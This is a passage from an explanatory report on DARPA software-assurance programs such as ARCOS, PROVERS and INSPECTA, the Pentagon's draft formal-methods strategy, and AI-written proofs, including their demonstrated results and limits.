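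The method also measures how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One formula for this is log[P(E|C)/P(E|not C)], which compares the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true with its probability if C is false. Suppose the drone has a 95% chance of passing a test if its filter works, and an 80% chance if the filter has a serious bug. Passing is about 1.2 times as likely with a working filter as with a faulty one, so it is weak evidence that the filter works. If a drone with a faulty filter had only a 5% chance of passing, the ratio would be 19. A useless test has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm gives it a score of zero.

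CLARISSA then adds up the doubts about the smaller claims. If an argument needs ten claims and the evaluators have 2% doubt about each, the total doubt is 20%. This cautious estimate keeps many small doubts from being overlooked in a large case. But the probabilities are subjective. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which considers the method for advanced AI systems, recommends it only where a rough estimate is enough. The CLARISSA researchers did not want systems to pass or fail based on these numbers.

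This answers the objection well but incompletely, because CLARISSA's automatic checks depend on rules that people write. Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the example of a father deciding whether a student is a safe driver for his son. The argument covers the student's driving but leaves out the condition of the car. Software could catch the omission if somebody had written a rule about cars. If neither the author nor the reviewers thought of the car's condition, the argument could still look complete.

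### What the teams reported

The most useful demonstration connected tools from DesCert, GE and CLARISSA. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* describes how Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues changed a program to use a version of log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, with a known vulnerability. The system detected the change and reran the two analyses that depended on it. These showed that the program no longer had one of its required security properties. The system recorded this in RACK, and CLARISSA attached an objection to the affected claim and colored it red.

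This shows that a code change could automatically reach the assurance case, one of the things ARCOS most needed to do. It does not show how the tools would perform on an unknown vulnerability or a large military system, and the researchers did not report how much time they saved.

Bloomfield (2024) reports in *Assuring Transformative Technologies* that language models translated claims from ordinary English into CLARISSA's format with about 96% accuracy. At that rate, a case with 500 claims would have about 20 errors, so someone would have to check the translations. Bloomfield's team also reconstructed a safety case for HARDENS, a demonstration of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, and could explain most of it with ten reusable arguments. Some of the original evidence was missing, although there were instructions for generating it. The team left out CLARISSA's confidence calculations and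 its conversion to logic, and did not assess whether the reactor system was acceptable.

Murugesan and colleagues say that people who wrote and evaluated aviation and nuclear assurance cases gave positive feedback. Traub writes in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* that Lockheed Martin users of ArcCert, a DARPA-supported tool, reported spending less time and effort preparing for certification, but gives no figures. DARPA does not seem to have published its independent assessment team's scores. A better test would give evaluators software with planted flaws and compare how many they found, and how quickly, with and without the tools.

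### Machine learning

ARCOS did not focus on machine-learned components, such as a neural network that recognizes obstacles. DARPA had a separate program for them, Assured Autonomy. These components are hard to certify because they learn their behavior from examples and may fail on inputs that differ from their training data.

Assured Autonomy researchers therefore worked on monitors that detect such differences, and on DARPA's idea of "dynamic" assurance cases, which a system can reevaluate while operating. In January 2020, DARPA described a trial of Vanderbilt University's tools on an underwater vehicle that had to inspect seafloor structures whose layout it had not seen before. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a later DARPA program on combining machine learning with logical reasoning.

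ARCOS researchers used machine learning in their own tools. Honeywell, for instance, experimented with language models that drafted software requirements, but people had to review the drafts because the models were not always reliable. The CLARISSA team thought the three-part structure of its ArduCopter case might suit learned software better than traditional aviation standards do. This is plausible, but the team did not test the structure on a learned component.

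### Was ARCOS a sequel to HACMS and CASE?

DARPA did not present ARCOS as growing out of HACMS or CASE. Its 2019 announcement of ARCOS mentioned neither program, and neither did Richards's abstract for a talk that year, HCSS's *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* (2019), although many people in the audience would have known both. ARCOS was also less committed to formal methods than HACMS, whose researchers tried to build software whose properties they could prove. ARCOS had to deal with software for which most of the evidence might be tests and paperwork.

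DARPA listed machine-readable languages for assurance cases among the advances that made ARCOS possible. HACMS had helped produce one, Resolute, which Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2014) introduced while working at the same Rockwell Collins research center as Richards. Richards almost certainly knew about it, but DARPA did not name it as a source for ARCOS. Siu described GE's work on CASE and ARCOS as part of "a dedicated technology campaign", which is good evidence that GE saw the projects as related, though DARPA may have had other reasons for funding them.

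The clearest official link between HACMS and ARCOS came in 2022, when Martin presented a DARPA framework by Scherlis and others that sorted 20 programs by how they contributed to building better military systems. It put both programs under "direct engineering evidence", HACMS for "security through formal evidence" and ARCOS for "integrating structures for evidence". But that group also included Assured Autonomy and three other programs, while CASE was under technical architecture. ARCOS was also listed under development practices.

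The grouping makes sense because a HACMS proof is the kind of evidence that ARCOS tools could help certifiers use. But DARPA drew up the framework more than three years after announcing ARCOS, so the framework is better evidence of how officials understood the programs in 2022 than of why Richards started ARCOS.

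## What became of ARCOS and its ideas in later programs?

ARCOS left behind a public collection of tools, but there is little evidence that military certifiers use them. DARPA has since concentrated on making proofs easier to produce and on persuading the military services to adopt the tools it already had.

### What ARCOS left behind

Vanderbilt University announced the ARCOS Tool Portal as a way to keep the program's simulators, verification tools, data and lessons available. According to Vanderbilt's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, anyone who creates an account can launch the evidence database RACK and follow a tutorial. The portal also has RACK's source code. Dey's *New Tool Portal* describes the site as a resource for certifiers as well as researchers.

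This makes the tools available, but no military office seems to have said publicly that it certified a system with them. In June 2024, Benjamin Bishop, a DARPA official who worked on moving technology into use, called the ARCOS approach viable. But as Judson reported for C4ISRNET, Bishop was more interested in whether the whole department could adopt it. He thought companies would need an incentive and people without PhDs would have to be able to use the tools. In September 2025, *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) listed ARCOS among the DARPA investments that the Army "can leverage", which describes an opportunity rather than something the Army had done.

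DARPA says that many of its formal methods tools have moved to the military services. *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation (Shull, 2026), reports over 20 successful transitions to acquisition programs but does not list them, so it is unclear whether any came from ARCOS. The closest thing to documented use is Lockheed Martin's experience with ArcCert, which involved a contractor preparing for certification rather than an official deciding whether to grant it.

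### PROVERS and the cost of maintaining proofs

ARCOS tools were supposed to help evaluators judge whatever evidence a developer had. PROVERS, which DARPA announced in March 2023 with Martin as manager, aims to improve the evidence itself by helping ordinary engineers produce proofs and keep them up to date.

Proofs are hard to keep up to date because each one applies to a particular version of a program. Suppose engineers prove that a drone's message filter never writes past the end of its memory buffer, and the proof assumes that no message is longer than 200 bytes. If a new radio sends 300-byte messages, the engineers have to enlarge the buffer. The new code may be just as safe, but every step of the proof that used the old limit fails, and an expert has to find and repair those steps. According to a Defense and Munitions article about BAE Systems' work on PROVERS, existing tools fail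 to scale because proofs must be rewritten after every change.

Proof engineering is an attempt to make this work more like ordinary software maintenance. Engineers can design programs that are easier to verify, organize proofs so that a change affects fewer steps, and let software attempt the repairs. The last idea drew on Proof Engineering, Adaptation, Repair, and Learning for Software (PEARLS), a smaller project that Martin was already running. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) credits PEARLS with demonstrating that machine learning could help generate and maintain proofs of large programs, though it gives no success rates. Machine learning suits this task because a model can suggest many bad repairs without much harm, as long as a reliable proof checker rejects them.

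PROVERS has three phases over 42 months. DARPA's *PROVERS* page divides the work among teams building tools, teams trying them on real platforms, a red team, and a separate federally funded research center responsible for "quantitative evaluation and evidence curation". DARPA does not explain why the center is separate, but the reason is probably the same as for a similar rule in ARCOS, that developers should not evaluate their own tools. "Evidence curation" was also the name of an ARCOS technical area. Martin managed both programs and may have brought the idea with him, although the PROVERS announcement cites HACMS as a precedent and does not mention ARCOS.

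DARPA does not seem to have publicly named a new manager for PROVERS since Martin left for Galois in 2025. In October 2025, Patrick Lincoln became director of the office that oversees the program. According to his DARPA biography, he previously led the SRI division that works on formal methods, among other subjects. SRI had worked on two ARCOS projects.

### From HACMS tools to INSPECTA

INSPECTA, a PROVERS project led by Darren Cofer at Collins Aerospace, is the clearest example of tools passing from one program to the next. *Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) traces its history from AGREE, Resolute and seL4 in HACMS to BriefCASE and HAMR in CASE. ARCOS does not appear in this history.

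An engineer using INSPECTA starts with a model of the system and writes a contract for each component. The contract for a thermostat might guarantee that the heater turns on whenever the temperature falls below a limit. AGREE checks that the contracts fit together. HAMR then generates an outline of each component in the programming language Rust and translates its contract for another tool, Verus. The engineer fills in the code, and Verus tries to prove automatically that it meets the contract. Finally, HAMR prepares the software to run on seL4, which keeps the components apart.

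Verus verifies the code inside components, which AGREE does not check. In CASE, SPLAT provided proofs only for the filters and monitors it generated. INSPECTA extends such proofs to code that engineers write themselves.

Other changes are meant to suit companies that do not employ formal methods experts. The Collins team is moving from AADL to SysML v2, a modeling language that major engineering software companies support. Hardin considers that support necessary for widespread adoption by defense contractors. Rust prevents most memory errors and looks familiar to C programmers. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, Cofer (2024) writes that AGREE can also run whenever an engineer submits a change to the model, and email the engineer if verification fails.

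The project is also trying to make seL4 less dependent on experts. Proofcraft, a verification company on the team, is separating the parts of the seL4 proof that apply to every processor from those that apply to only one. Verifying seL4 on new hardware should then take less work. This separation could have helped with the CASE demonstration on Chinook avionics, where the existing proofs did not cover the processor.

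### What INSPECTA has achieved so far

The first large demonstration used RapidEdge, Collins software that lets several drones carry out a mission together. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission. The simulated drones behaved as real ones had in an earlier flight demonstration.

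This was useful but preliminary. RapidEdge needed several processor cores, and seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two of its applications ran outside seL4 as part of the simulation. As in the Little Bird retrofit, putting the old software in a virtual machine was only a first step. Collins planned to add a firewall and other protections in the next two phases, along with a "sandbox" where the military could quickly approve and deploy new functions.

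In a second result, from May 2026, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues used AI to write the contracts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, they gave OpenAI's Codex the requirements for an infant incubator, a standard teaching example. At first, Codex ran for 33 minutes and used about 19 million input tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads) without finishing one block of contracts.

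The researchers then gave Codex reusable rules for translating English into contracts. One rule is that when an output "shall not be changed", the contract must include a variable that stores the previous output. When verification failed, Codex received the error and tried again, up to a limit. With this help, it produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of text, tables and figures, using about 4.9 million input tokens. In another experiment, it took under 20 minutes to fix about 17 errors in the incubator's program and get the code through every check.

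These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a new system, because the researchers used the incubator both for the rules' worked examples and as the benchmark. Their before-and-after videos also use different versions of the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the upgrade. The checks could show that the code met the contracts, but not that the contracts captured what the English meant. The team planned to try Rust code on seL4 and a drone example next.

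Cofer still described barriers to adoption by defense companies in the abstract for a July 2026 keynote, published in CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026).

### Trying the tools on weapons already in service

DARPA's Resilient Software Systems Capstone takes tools from several programs and tests them on military systems in use. DARPA and the services share the cost of the projects, which last about 24 months each. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* page says the projects will measure security, cost, time and the expertise that engineers need, and contribute to a guide for other programs. Another goal, close to the original purpose of ARCOS, is to speed up authority to operate, the official permission to put a system into use.

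The Air Force chose General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper drone as the first system. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that testing can take 12 to 18 months in a typical upgrade of an older weapon. The tools are supposed to help by building models of the software's behavior directly from existing code, finding problems earlier, and producing documents for security and airworthiness approvals.

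The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles with it. That is a sensible way to start, but the costs and delays could be worse elsewhere. DARPA was also working with the Army, Navy and NASA. Mills and colleagues say the Army was considering a group of related systems instead of a single vehicle. DARPA does not seem to have published results from any of these projects as of early December 2026.

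The Resilient Software Systems Accelerator funds smaller, 18-month projects in which a tool developer works with a defense contractor. According to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator* page, a red team attacks the system, the developers apply their tools, and a red team attacks it again. This should be much better evidence than a count of transitions. But as in HACMS, without a comparison group it will be hard to separate the effect of formal methods from that of engineers fixing what the first attack revealed.

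### The 80 to 90% estimate

Mills and colleagues write that DARPA estimates broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they do not explain the calculation. The closest support is DARPA's statement that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in the MITRE CVE, a large public catalog, relate to parsing. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data, such as a document or a radio message, and works out its structure. DARPA has tools for building parsers with proofs of memory safety.

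Even if that figure is right, it does not establish the larger claim. The catalog is not a sample of flaws in weapons, and a verified parser would not necessarily prevent every bug "related to parsing." Some important weaknesses are not software bugs. Cofer's 2024 presentation quotes a report to Congress about tests in which testers took control of weapons systems with fairly simple techniques, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Formal methods can check that a system encrypts its messages, but they will not stop someone from choosing a bad password. The estimate is best treated as DARPA's hope for what the tools could do.

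### The Pentagon's draft strategy

In its report on the 2026 defense authorization act, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production. Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, presented a draft in May 2026. Its three parts are measuring costs and benefits in defense work, fitting the tools into normal software development, and giving companies reasons to use them.

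Shull blames a shortage of experts, a lack of policies that recognize and reward formal methods, the difficulty of combining specialized tools with existing work, and a "misconception" that the methods cost too much and take too long. But the Pentagon is still collecting the evidence that would settle whether this is a misconception. A 2025 assessment of one acquisition found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, though Shull gives no figures, and the Capstone projects are supposed to gather more data through 2028. Contractors may therefore be right to worry about the cost. Richards had already identified the policy problem when he argued for certification criteria that count formal analysis as evidence.

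The draft also proposes five levels of assurance, so that a program can start with cheaper methods and do more where the risk justifies it.

| Level | What a contractor would deliver | DARPA programs listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture | ARCOS, V-SPELLS |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | SafeDocs, V-SPELLS, HARDEN |
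| 3 | Certificates of memory safety | V-SPELLS, along with the Rust language |
| 4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties | Varied |
| 5 | Full specifications of what the software should do, with proofs of security against defined threats | ARCOS, SafeDocs, AMP and others |

Shull suggests that many programs could benefit from the lighter methods near the top of the table. He does not explain why ARCOS appears at both ends of the table, but it may be because its teams built tools for analyzing existing systems as well as tools for organizing proofs and other evidence. HACMS, CASE and PROVERS do not appear by name, although proofs of stated properties were central to all three.

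The Pentagon marked its plan as pre-decisional, and asked the audience how the government should write requirements for a security upgrade and how it would know whether the work had succeeded. It does not seem to have published a final strategy by early December 2026. DARPA took a firmer position in its June 2026 call for research, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), which named formal methods as the agency's "preferred method" for making software resilient.

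### When AI writes the proofs

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, about 375 times the length of the seL4 proof. However, the properties were much simpler than those proved for seL4. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they concern whether 239 test programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed check, given inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A week later, Leip's *Announcing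 Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are far more common.

Certifiers still have to decide whether the statement proved is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked an AI tool to formalize a mistaken piece of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement applied to nothing and could be proved despite the error. A careless specification for a drone could go wrong in the same way, by assuming conditions that never occur in flight.

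The software that a proof relies on can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the code that the proof language Lean uses to run programs, found during tests of a verified compression program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they assumed. A certifier would need that list for every proof, and to know which entries a new radio or processor had made false. RACK and CLARISSA could help track this, but people would still have to judge whether the assumptions were reasonable.
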